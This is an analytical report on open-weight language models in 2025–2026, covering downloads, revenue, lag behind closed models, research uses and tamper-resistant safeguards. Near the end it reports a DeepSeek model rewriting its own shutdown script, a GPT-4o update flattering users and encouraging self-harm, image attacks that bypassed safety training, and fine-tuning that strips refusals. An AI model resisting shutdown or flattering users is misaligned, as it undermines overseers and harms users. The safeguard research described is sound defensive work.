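OpenAI's two gpt-oss models of August 2025 were its first open language models since GPT-2 in 2019. By May 2026 they had 106 million downloads. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. The larger gpt-oss had 20 times as many downloads as that benchmark six months after release, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 11 times as many after two months. Both models have roughly 120 billion parameters, a size at which Qwen is less dominant.

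American companies released few very large models of their own. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) summarises Hugging Face's figures for January to July 2026. The largest new Chinese model each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. In five of the seven months, the largest original American model had under 130 billion. The exceptions were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion, and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, with 952 billion.

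Most of the American uploads above 100 billion parameters were fine-tuned, quantised or converted versions of Chinese models. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 models in those months, more than any other American company, but AMD had no original base model above 100 billion parameters. Counting uploads by country therefore overstates the American recovery.

More original models arrived in the autumn. According to 凤凰网科技, Inkling-2-Mini collected likes on the Hub faster than any earlier Western model, and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B, released under the Apache 2.0 licence, reached 1.25 million downloads. Meta's larger Muse Spark Open has the revenue and branding conditions described earlier.

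Amazon released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December. In its launch announcement, Amazon (2026) ranks Ergo first among American open models on all seven coding tests it reports. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on three of the four public tests.

### Chips, cloud services and developers

A company that sells chips can afford to give models away, because people need chips to run them. Nvidia and AMD tune most of their releases for their own hardware, and Hugging Face regards the models partly as demonstrations of what the chips can do. Nvidia also gains from other companies' releases. About half the leading models on the Hub come with no information about the chips they were trained on, but roughly four in five of the rest were trained on Nvidia's.

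Amazon, which sells both chips and cloud computing, released its first open-weight model, Ergo, in 2026. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Amazon's customers had asked for an open-weight model from an American provider. They can download Ergo or rent it through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) describes a version on Amazon's own chips that produces 2,200 tokens a second, compared with just over 400 for the standard version. A TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) said it was unclear how easily people could at first run the model elsewhere, because Amazon had optimised it for those chips.

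Alibaba also has a cloud business, and it benefits from the developers Qwen attracts. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives in summer 2026, 2.6 times as many as Meta's models had. The number was growing by about 200 a day and had passed 170,000 by the end of November. Developers who have written software and training scripts for one Qwen model can switch to the next with little work, so each release starts with a large group of likely users.

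Free models can also hurt competitors. If good models become cheap, OpenAI and Anthropic lose income, while a chipmaker or cloud company may gain from the extra use. Few companies would announce that they release models to hurt competitors, so this motive has to be inferred from who stands to benefit. It doesn't explain Amazon's release well, because Amazon also plans to run its partners' models on the same fast chips and earns money whichever model the customer picks.

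### A third of the use, 4% of the revenue

Mozilla estimates that open models account for roughly a third of "real-world AI usage" but only 4% of the revenue. The low revenue matters less to Nvidia and Amazon, which make their money elsewhere, than to companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which depend on selling access to their models. This probably explains why the licences of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 put conditions on other firms that sell access. DeepSeek instead raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026.

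The usage figure is less certain. According to Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, Mozilla relied on a developer survey and OpenRouter's data. The Open Source Initiative, citing the same report, gives open models 20% of tokens instead of a third. If open models process a third of tokens and receive 4% of revenue, they earn about a twelfth as much per token as closed models, or about a sixth as much if their share of tokens is 20%.

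Open models also handled nearly a third of AI requests on the hosting platform Vercel in June 2026, according to 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. But customers of OpenRouter and Vercel are developers who can easily switch to a cheaper model. Their requests don't include conversations in the ChatGPT app or the work that companies do with open models on their own machines. *Economies of Open Intelligence* rejected OpenRouter as a measure of open-model use because it has a limited user base and favours models that are hard to reach elsewhere. A third is therefore a reasonable estimate for developers who can easily switch models, but probably too high for AI use as a whole.

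Price explains much of why users choose open models. AI Founders' *Open Models Now Match the Frontier on Code* (2026) compares Z.ai's GLM models with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The list price for a million tokens of output is $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $50 for Fable 5, about eleven times as much. The saving per task is smaller on DeepSWE, a test made from real programming tasks. GLM-5.3 cost $3.99 per task and solved 69% of them, while Fable 5 cost $13.41 per task and solved 70%. If a model with a low price per token writes more tokens, that can reduce the saving.

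In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. Open models reached finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers complained most about the cost of computing (27%) and about security and compliance (26%). Only 17% said the models weren't good enough.

Reliability is another obstacle. Microsoft and Hugging Face ran each of 507 business tasks 20 times, and Anthropic's Opus 5 consistently solved 173 more of them than Kimi K3 did. An average score can hide this difference, which matters to a company that wants a model to process refunds.

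*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that open models have only recently begun to do paid work. It says nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for anything economically valuable, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich. The claim about R1 is probably too strong. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 handled up to 75.6% of the open-model tokens in OpenRouter's data in June 2025, and some of the developers using them were presumably paying for useful work.

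### Three counts of Chinese and American downloads

Published figures for China's share of downloads range from 17% to more than half, because the people who compile them count different things.

| Source | Period | What it covers | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Economies of Open Intelligence* | August 2024 to August 2025 | Models of all kinds less than a year old, with one download per user per day | 17.1% | 15.8% |
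| Hugging Face, spring 2026 | February 2025 to February 2026 | Downloads on the Hub | 41% | 36.5% |
| Lambert and Brand | November 2023 to March 2026 | About 1,500 leading language models | 1.15 billion (56%) | 723 million (35%) |

The second row, from daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, looks very different from the first, but China's standing relative to the United States is nearly the same in both. In the first row, 57.6% of downloads went to models from individuals or international online groups, which the researchers did not assign to any country. Among Chinese and American models alone, China's share is 52% in the first row and 53% in the second.

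The same calculation gives China 61% in Lambert and Brand's count, and 66% for the twelve months to March 2026 alone. They left out image generators and models that only classify or index text, a group that includes some very popular American models. They also assigned each model to the country where its developer is headquartered. Their count is the best of the three for judging which chatbots people build on, while *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives a better picture of the Hub as a whole.

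Alibaba's own figure for Qwen is larger, at more than 3 billion downloads. Fortune (2026) reported that these came "in the past six months", and compared them with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. CCPIT, a Chinese trade body, describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total across all platforms, whereas the other two figures cover only Hugging Face. CCPIT's version is more plausible, because six months at Qwen's February 2026 rate on Hugging Face would give about 0.9 billion.

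### Automated downloads

The Hub's public counter records a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files. Software developers often run automatic tests each time they change their code, and a test may download a small model on every run. For example, the tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, regularly download Meta's OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone uses now. A test that downloads a model 200 times a day adds 200 to that model's daily count.

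For large models, by contrast, download counts understate use. A hosting company can download Kimi K3 once and serve it to a million people, and the Hub will record only one download.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* corrects for some of this. Its researchers used Hugging Face's internal records to count each user once a day. They also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software accounts for many of those. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) applied the same age limit to the public data and found that Chinese models had over 45% of downloads among the leading recent models in 2025, far above 17.1%. The two figures cover different periods and selections of models, but repeated downloads may well account for part of the gap.

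Neither correction helps with large models that companies copy once. Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from the older part of their data and left the newer part unfiltered. They argue that the errors don't change the main trends, since data on derivatives and on OpenRouter use shows similar trends.

Derivative counts can also mislead. Lambert and Brand discounted a June 2024 jump in Qwen derivatives because most of it was spam. By September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent was creating about one in seven new repositories on the Hub.

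### A few models take nearly all the downloads

theCUBE Research reports that 1.5% of the Hub's repositories received 99.2% of all downloads, and 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 in their lifetime. With 2.96 million models on the Hub, 1.5% is about 44,000. Many of the others are tests, intermediate versions or models that someone made for one project, so a low count doesn't mean the work was wasted.

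Among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters received 83% of downloads, and those with over 100 billion received about 1%. Most of the small models are not chatbots. At the time of the snapshot in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, the most downloaded model on the Hub detected explicit images. Among the language models Lambert and Brand studied, those with 7 to 9 billion parameters were the most popular, with a third of downloads.

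Concentration among developers fell from 2021 to 2024, as hobbyists adapted Stable Diffusion, and began to rise again in 2025 with DeepSeek and Qwen. Three new intermediaries, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, mostly convert other developers' models to run on ordinary computers. They received over 22% of downloads of recent models and have a good deal of influence over which models people can easily run at home.

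### What derivatives inherit

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* uses methods from biology to study what passes from a base model to its derivatives. One of its family trees begins with IBM's Granite 3.1, which has 146 descendants. Eighteen were made directly from it, five by fine-tuning and the rest by quantisation. Only two of the eighteen have descendants of their own, and one of those lines gives the tree five generations.

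The researchers measured how similar models' descriptions on the Hub were, giving rare words more weight than common ones. Models from the same family were more alike than models picked at random. In asexual reproduction, a parent and child are nearly identical, and two siblings differ slightly more. Fine-tuned models showed the reverse, with siblings more alike than parent and child.

Models fine-tuned from the same base can resemble each other more than they resemble the base, because different people make the same changes. Suppose a base model lists ten languages and Meta's Llama licence. If two people fine-tune it independently and each lists only English and the Apache licence, their models will match each other and differ from the base. Across the Hub, derivatives drifted from many languages towards English alone, and their model cards became shorter and relied more on templates.

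These similarities are between the models' descriptions rather than their weights. A fine-tuned model may still write good French even if its maker listed only English. The drift is good evidence of what uploaders want and how much effort they put into documentation, but little evidence of what the models can do.

### How to measure the lag

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives a simple rule. If an open model with score $S$ comes out on date $D$, and $T$ is the first date on which any closed model scored $S$ or more, then

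$$\text{lag} = D - T$$

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this to an Artificial Analysis index that puts old and new models on one scale. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. On 3 December, 93 days after Fable 5.1 reached that level, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model. The second gap grows by one day every day until someone releases a better open model.

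Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind at release. Chinese developers were therefore about three months ahead of American ones. Earlier releases show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

Epoch AI, a research group, averages the gap over time instead of comparing single releases. On its own index, the best open models have trailed by about four months and 8 points since January 2026. In October 2025 it had found a gap of 3.5 months and 7 points, so the gap has changed little. Hugging Face's range of two to five months comes from a different index.

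Mozilla gets 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can finish half the time, measured by how long a person would need. The best closed models managed tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and the closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months. At that rate, growing by a factor of 1.74 takes

$$5.5 \times \log_2 1.74 \approx 4.4 \text{ months}$$

Mozilla also found a shorter doubling time for open models, 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but Epoch found a steady gap, which is a reason to doubt that they will.

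All these methods put the best open model roughly two to five months behind, but they can only include closed models that the public has seen. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Epoch's account of its result, Edwards and Emberson (2026) warn that the true gap is probably larger whenever a company has a better model that it hasn't made public.

### Short lags and wide gaps

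When open models trail closed ones by a few months, the two can tie on one test and get very different scores on another. The table uses the scores in Amazon's announcement, most of them from Amazon's own test runs. The last column gives the better score of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both from the previous generation of closed models.

| Test | Best open (%) | Best closed (%) | Previous closed generation (%) |
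|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 77.9 | 75.2 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 63.3 | 65.2 | 20.8 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (harder programming) | 31.5 | 69.9 | 31.2 |
| ProgramBench (writing whole programs) | 24.1 | 68.8 | 21.7 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 35.7 | 70.2 | 9.0 |

Open models have caught up with closed models on some programming tests but are a generation behind on others. A company that chose an open model based on DeepSWE alone would badly underestimate how far it trails closed models on the hardest jobs.

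Hugging Face reported that open models scored 13% on scientific tasks and closed models 63%, but it apparently did not include Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 35.7% (last row). AI Founders argue that a 50-point difference is more than a lag of a few months. However, the previous closed models scored under 10% (last column), which suggests that the lag may be that short. Closed models improved enormously in one generation, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has already made part of the same jump. Until other open models do too, a laboratory that wants an AI to do this kind of scientific work has a strong reason to pay for a closed one.

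## What open weights have done for the pace of research

Supporters of releasing model weights often say that open weights speed up experimentation. This combines four claims: researchers can run experiments that a closed model's interface would not allow, their experiments cost less, other people can repeat them, and more people can take part. The evidence for the first claim is strong. The other three are only partly true, and nobody has measured how much faster research has gone as a result.

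### Experiments that need the weights

Miller and colleagues studied what researchers do with open weights by reading papers on eight families of open language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3. For each family, they took up to 100 of the most cited papers that named it in the title or abstract, and kept those that used the model in a way no closed model's interface would have allowed. This left 258 papers from 2019 to 2024, or 242 without duplicates. They sorted the uses into seven types.

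| Use | What the researchers do | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Adapt the model to a task or subject | 67% |
| Examination | Analyse its weights or what happens inside it as it runs | 27% |
| Compression | Make it smaller, for example by quantisation | 27% |
| Modification | Change it in some other way, often to make it faster or better behaved | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | Widen its general knowledge with a large body of new text | 8% |
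| Combination | Merge models, or join a language model to an image model | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measure how it runs on different chips | 1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several of these things. Some companies offer limited fine-tuning or examination of their closed models, but the other five uses always need the weights. For comparison, Miller and colleagues read 137 papers that used closed models, mainly GPT-4 and Claude 3. Nearly all only prompted the model and studied its answers. Miller and colleagues had to search specifically for papers that fine-tuned a closed model, and they found eight, all using GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

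The percentages show that people who have the weights use them for many things besides prompting. Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted an open model, so the percentages don't measure how much research needs weights.

Researchers in one study in the sample worked out how a model's feed-forward layers, which sit between the attention layers and process each token separately, build up its prediction of the next word. They had to read what each layer adds to the vector passing through the model, which they couldn't have done through an interface that returns little more than the finished text. Another group edited single layers and found that small edits to one particular layer were enough to produce badly behaved answers on subjects such as biotechnology and finance.

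An example from alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend, is a training method called SimPO, from the University of Virginia and Princeton. Developers often train a chatbot on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. SimPO gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ the score

$$\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the answer, $|y|$ is its length in tokens and $\beta$ is a constant. Training pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's by a set margin. The usual method also compares the model with a frozen copy of itself, and SimPO saves memory by doing without the copy. Its inventors fine-tuned two open models with it and called one of the results the strongest eight-billion-parameter model of its time. Through a company's interface they could have uploaded their pairs of answers, but not replaced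 the formula that the training uses.

*Modelpedia* (2026) examines findings rather than methods. It used a language model to extract 1,026 findings about existing AI models from 2024 and 2025 papers at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and sorted them by type of evidence. An observational finding describes a pattern without measuring it against anything. A correlational one compares measurements across models, layers or conditions but changes nothing inside the model. An interventional one changes something inside the model and records the effect, which is the best way to learn what causes a behaviour.

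Closed models had almost no interventional findings, since outsiders can't access their internals. More surprisingly, most findings about open models were also correlational, even though researchers had the access they needed to intervene. The true share of interventional findings may be even lower, because the software that picked papers for *Modelpedia* gave extra points for terms such as "activation patching", an interventional method.

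### How many papers use open models

Several studies have counted which models researchers choose, and their results are very different. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which holds most of the published research on language processing. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles from all fields and found 157,446 that used a language model. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined 522,248 papers that cite an AI model of any kind. Hugging Face's autumn report compared papers at three large AI conferences, according to *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (凤凰网, 2026).

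| Source | Papers | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | ACL archive, 2023 to June 2026 | Papers with at least one model of each kind | 53.6% open, 47.8% closed |
| Dunivin | Papers using one model family, January to June 2026 | Papers whose one family is open | 44.0% |
| Dunivin | Papers using several families, same months | Papers with at least one open family | 87.2% |
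| Trišović and colleagues | All sciences, 2019 to 2024 | Models that researchers used or adapted | 78% open |
| Hugging Face | Latest NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML | Papers using only open models against papers using only closed ones | 3 to 1 |

Trišović and colleagues get a high figure partly because they include image models, which scientists have long downloaded to sort or measure pictures. Image models made up 62% of all use, and language models only 25%. Use of closed models started from a very low base but grew by 423% a year between 2020 and 2023, compared with 24% for open models.

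Dunivin separates papers by the number of model families they use because the choice of an open model means something different in each case. Researchers comparing ten models will naturally include an open one. Those who need a single model, for example to classify newspaper articles, have to decide which suits the job best, and more than half of them still chose a closed one in 2026. Dong and colleagues count both kinds of paper together. They also divide by all papers, including those that used no large language model, whereas Dunivin divides only by papers that used one.

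The three-to-one ratio leaves out every paper that used both kinds of model. Suppose that out of 100 papers, 55 use both, 15 use only open models, 5 use only closed ones and 25 use neither. Open models then appear in 70 papers and closed ones in 60, but among papers that use only one kind, open models lead three to one. Overlap like this probably explains much of the difference. At the main ACL conferences, open models appeared in 69–72% of papers and closed ones in 57–63%, so at least a quarter of the papers must have used both.

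None of these counts measures how often researchers needed the weights. A paper counts as using an open model even if the researchers only sent questions to Llama through a hosting company, when a closed model might have worked just as well. Trišović and colleagues come closest, because they also recorded whether researchers adapted the model. Researchers did so in 40% of cases with open models and 18% with closed ones.

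The recent growth also has little to do with a preference for openness. Among papers that used a single model family, the share using GPT fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026. Qwen's share reached 22.0%, while Llama's fell from a peak of 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6%. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. Open models from elsewhere were used in 15.0% of the papers from Chinese institutions and 18.5% of the papers with no visible link. If researchers at Chinese institutions had been choosing models for their openness, they would likely have used the other open models more than other researchers did, too.

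Dunivin concludes that the rise is "not a general turn toward open science". Price, language and familiarity may matter more. The comparison between countries is less certain than the overall trend, because Dunivin could find the institution's country for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that relied on Qwen.

### What an experiment costs

Open weights clearly save money on experiments that change a model, because the alternative is to train one from scratch, which can cost millions of dollars. They save less on experiments that only involve asking a model questions, and how much depends on the model. In September 2026, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the leading closed model on a general index, at 60% of the price.

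Cheap prompting makes some large studies practical. Dong and colleagues used Google's Gemma 4 to extract data from the full text of 74,029 papers. They then checked the results by running every paper through a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, whereas a team paying by the token might have checked only a sample. The two models' results matched 96.7% of the time.

Open models save less money for people without chips. Dong and colleagues compared countries and found that where the share of papers using open models was ten percentage points higher, income per person was 20–33% higher, depending on the year. Use of closed models had the weakest link with wealth. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense. A researcher with a laptop and a small grant can send a few thousand prompts to a closed model, while fine-tuning an open one means buying or renting hardware. Companies that host open models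 help with prompting, but not much with fine-tuning.

Cost also leads researchers to use small models. In the ACL papers, half the mentions of open models with a known size were of models with at most eight billion parameters. Kimi K3 has about 350 times that number. Trišović and colleagues found that across the sciences, nearly three quarters of the models researchers adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters, while nearly three quarters of the models developers built that year had more.

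A small model is enough for many purposes, such as counting cells in a photograph. But a study of how language models reason, or of how to make them safe, is more useful if its results hold for the models most people use, and an experiment on an eight-billion-parameter model can't show that by itself.

Trišović and colleagues suspect that small models are holding science back. Since 2020, papers that used a model ten times as large have appeared in journals with an impact factor 0.9 higher and received 1.2 times as many citations, after adjusting for field and year. But rich laboratories can afford larger models and also have other advantages, so model size may not be the cause.

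### Repeating an experiment

Companies retire closed models when it no longer pays to run them. By June 2026, 71.6% of the ACL papers that used a major closed model relied on at least one deprecated version, meaning one whose retirement the provider had announced. Providers had already shut down at least one of the models used in 34.3% of the papers, and every major closed model used in 6.6% of them (1,348 papers). The number of papers relying on deprecated models had nearly tripled since late 2025.

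Dong and colleagues regard these as minimum figures because authors are often vague about which models they used, and only 14.0% of mentions included the exact version. However, many of the affected papers also used models that still exist, so a reader could repeat part of the work.

Retirement is only one of the difficulties. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, describe three ways in which a closed model can undermine a conclusion:

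- **Versions.** A provider can change a model without changing its name. On a test of recognising prime numbers, results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions.
- **Credit.** A closed product may contain hidden instructions, filters, a search engine or several models. If it does well at arithmetic, the reason could be a calculator attached to the language model.
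- **Missing information.** Many measures of how confident a model is need the probability it assigned to each answer, and a chat window shows only the answer.

How much researchers need lasting access to a model depends on what they want to show. If an AI produces a correct proof or a working program, anyone can check it, even if the model no longer exists. Testing whether one model is more truthful than another requires fixed versions of both. Explaining the mechanism behind a behaviour requires the weights and sometimes the training data. Most open-weight developers don't publish their training data.

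Open weights make it possible to repeat an experiment, but don't guarantee it. The same file can give different answers on different chips, with different software or after quantisation, and its owner can replace or delete it. Michaelov and colleagues therefore recommend recording the hardware, software and quantisation used, and keeping a copy of the file where the licence allows. Dong and colleagues cite an attempt to reproduce 85 studies that relied on OpenAI's models. None could be fully reproduced, for several reasons, including deprecated models. Without a similar attempt on studies that used open models, it is hard to tell how much more reproducible they would be.

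Researchers may also lose interest in a model long before anyone deletes it. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracks the use of 62 language models in scientific papers up to 2025. Use of a typical model rises, peaks and falls. The peak came about 4 years after release for models released in 2019, and about 1.5 years after release for those released in 2023. With each later release year, the time to the peak fell by 27%, and the time use stayed above half its peak fell by 23%.

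The data end in 2025, so a model from 2023 could not show a late peak. This probably exaggerates the trend toward earlier peaks, although Trišović still found the trend after varying the minimum age of the models. A model's release year was a better predictor of how long scientists would use it than whether its weights were open. An open model can stay available for decades, but if everyone has moved on after three years, few people will repeat the old experiments or build on their results.

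### Who takes part

Hugging Face wrote in spring 2026 that individual users could create competitive models more easily than ever before, and its autumn figures are consistent with this. From 1 January to 20 November 2026, people and programs uploaded 18,400 new datasets for scientific research, up from 4,200 in the same period of 2025, and the number of new scientific models rose from about 6,200 to 14,800. However, these figures count uploads, and one person can upload many datasets or models.

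Published papers give less support to the idea that open weights spread research more widely. Dong and colleagues measured how concentrated the use of each kind of model was among institutions, on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 (all at one institution). Closed models fell from 0.98 in 2021 to about 0.82 in 2026. Open models of up to ten billion parameters ended at almost the same level, and those above 70 billion were still at 0.90. By this measure, paid interfaces have spread language models among institutions as much as small downloadable models have, while large downloadable models remain mostly at institutions that can afford to run them.

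These figures leave out everyone who experiments without publishing, such as the hobbyists who adapted Stable Diffusion. Open weights probably make the most difference to them, because they have no research grant to pay for access.

The newcomers also tend to work on the same few models. In the ACL papers, Meta's models appeared in 15,126 papers, Alibaba's in 8,788 and Mistral's in 5,359. Findings from so few models can fail to generalize, as when some reinforcement-learning results in 2025 held for Qwen but not for other models. Vision-language research carries a similar risk because so many of its models derive from a few earlier ones. Closed-model research is even more concentrated, though, with OpenAI's models in 95% of the papers. If a peculiarity of GPT-4 has misled researchers, outsiders would find it much harder to discover why.

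### Experiments run by AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, for example by writing code, running it and reacting to the result. The Hugging Face Hub gained about two million repositories in the first ten months of 2026. In September, one in seven new repositories came from self-identified agents, which amounts to nearly 29,000 if September was an average month. According to 凤凰网, 6,500 of these were Spaces, which are small web applications that often demonstrate a model. In April the number of Spaces from agents was about 3,000.

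The number of repositories uploaded by agents shows that agents now do a noticeable part of the routine work around open models, but not how many research questions they choose or answer. A person may have designed and run a whole study and asked an agent only to upload the files. The count also misses the work of agents that don't identify themselves.

With open weights, an agent can download a model, change it, test it and start again without waiting for a person to approve each step. Even an agent that runs on a closed model could fine-tune an open one. Dunivin used such an agent, OpenAI's Codex, to compile a first list of model names and write the first rules for recognising Chinese surnames, then checked and corrected both.

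If agents take over more of this work, the number of experiments will depend less on people's time and more on the supply of chips. Mistakes could also multiply. Suppose an agent tests 100 changes to a training method, none of which has any effect, at the usual 5% significance level. About five will look like improvements by chance. If the agent uploads only those five, other people and agents may build on them. The remedies from 2025, such as testing on several model families and running controls with random rewards, would catch many of these errors, but they would use up some of the time the agent saved.

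### How much would have happened anyway

These figures don't measure how much open weights sped up research, because they cover only the research that took place and not what the same people would have done without open weights. Some would have used a closed model, some would have trained a small model of their own, and some would have worked on another subject. The growing number of papers doesn't measure the speedup either, because AI has also made papers quicker to write. Dong and colleagues cite a finding that authors who use AI assistance publish over 30% more.

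The closest thing to causal evidence is that people who did research on language models became significantly more active on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, after Meta released its first LLaMA. The timing and the many projects that explicitly used LLaMA are consistent with the release having caused the increase. But ChatGPT had come out three months earlier and GPT-4 followed within three weeks, and both drew people into the field, so it is difficult to separate LLaMA's effect from the general excitement.

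Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, examine the pace of research indirectly, through an economic model of companies' choices. In it, a developer decides how open to make its AI model, and other firms then decide whether to build on it. What those firms learn helps the developer improve its next model, which attracts more users. Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. Companies release weights anyway, so they must expect to gain later.

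This supports the idea that outside experiments feed back into better models, but it doesn't measure the effect. The estimated size of the later gain depends on the assumption that companies choose sensibly, and a company might have other long-term reasons to release weights, such as selling chips or cloud services.

How much open weights speed up research also depends on whether one means a single release or all of them. If Meta had not released Llama 3, researchers could have tested SimPO on Mistral or Qwen with little delay, but they could hardly have tested it at all if no company had released a strong model. The gain in speed from any one model is probably modest once good alternatives exist, but the gain from open weights as a whole must be large in fields such as interpretability. A good test would take models that were available only through an API for months, and compare what outsiders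 published before and after the weights were released. This would at least hold the model constant.

### Whether faster research is a good thing

Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI* says open AI could drive innovation, growth and "shared prosperity" if companies and governments promote it instead of restricting it. It compares today's worries with those of politicians in the early years of the commercial internet, who feared that encryption would help people with bad intentions.

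People who think developers are already making AI more capable faster than anyone can make it safe see faster research as a drawback, because reaching a more powerful model sooner leaves less time to test it, write laws and prepare defences. Jamison and Yu's account makes this worry more pressing, since it implies that companies release weights partly to get to a better model sooner.

The two sides would disagree less if open weights mainly sped up safety research, but safety research is hard to separate from research that makes models more capable. SimPO makes a model follow people's preferences more closely, which also makes it a better product. In another study that Miller and colleagues describe, researchers used a model's internals to design images that controlled its output more than 80% of the time. One image got the model to ignore its safety training, and another extracted private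 information from the conversation. Developers need to know about such weaknesses, but attackers could use the same knowledge.

There is still reason to think that releasing weights helps safety research proportionally more than it helps work on capabilities. A company can make its models more capable without publishing weights, as the leading closed developers do, but outside researchers who want to study the inside of a capable model have almost no alternative to open weights. In absolute terms, release may well help capabilities more, because far more people fine-tune open models to improve them than study how they work. Anyone worried mainly about the speed of AI progress could reasonably accept the release of models well behind the leading ones, since these are good enough for much of the safety research and do little to advance the most powerful systems. That compromise is becoming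 harder to maintain because open models are only two to five months behind.

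## 2024–2026: safeguards meant to survive the release of weights

Monitoring, account bans and filters run on a developer's servers, so a downloaded model comes without them. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the safety organisation Concordia AI found that one DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them.

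A company can also withdraw a closed model. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in this way, as it had more than three million downloads a month.

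After release, only the safeguards in the weights remain. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but later training can remove those refusals. Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that are more tamper-resistant, meaning that they survive further training intended to remove them. Casper and colleagues expect every such safeguard to fail eventually against someone with enough data and computing power, so the practical aim is to make tampering slow and expensive.

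### Training that anticipates tampering

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, simulates tampering while the developer still has the model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start from a model with an ordinary safeguard, which need not be durable. The software makes a temporary copy, briefly trains it to undo the safeguard, and measures how well this worked. It then adjusts the original so that the same attempt would work less well, and repeats the process with other simulated attacks. The training minimises

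$$\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_a\big[L_{\text{tamper}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2\,L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $a$ for a simulated attack and $a(\theta)$ for the weights after that attack. $L_{\text{tamper}}$ is high when the attack has worked, $L_{\text{keep}}$ is high when the original has lost ordinary abilities, and the two constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance. Without the second term, the training could succeed by ruining the model, since a model that produces only nonsense gives no dangerous help.

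TAR treats the simulated attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so it can apply the correction computed for the attacked copy directly to the original. An exact calculation would require too much computing because it would have to trace how each change to the original weights affects every step of the attack.

The choice of $L_{\text{tamper}}$ was crucial. An earlier method aimed to maximize the attacker's prediction errors. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the errors rose sharply for the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell back to a low level. They had more success training the attacked copy to spread its probability evenly over the possible next tokens, which kept its predictions uncertain throughout the attack.

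"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested its method, TAR, against up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, many of them not used in training. It measured the result with multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Ordinary safeguards failed after a handful of training steps, while TAR's reportedly lasted for hundreds.

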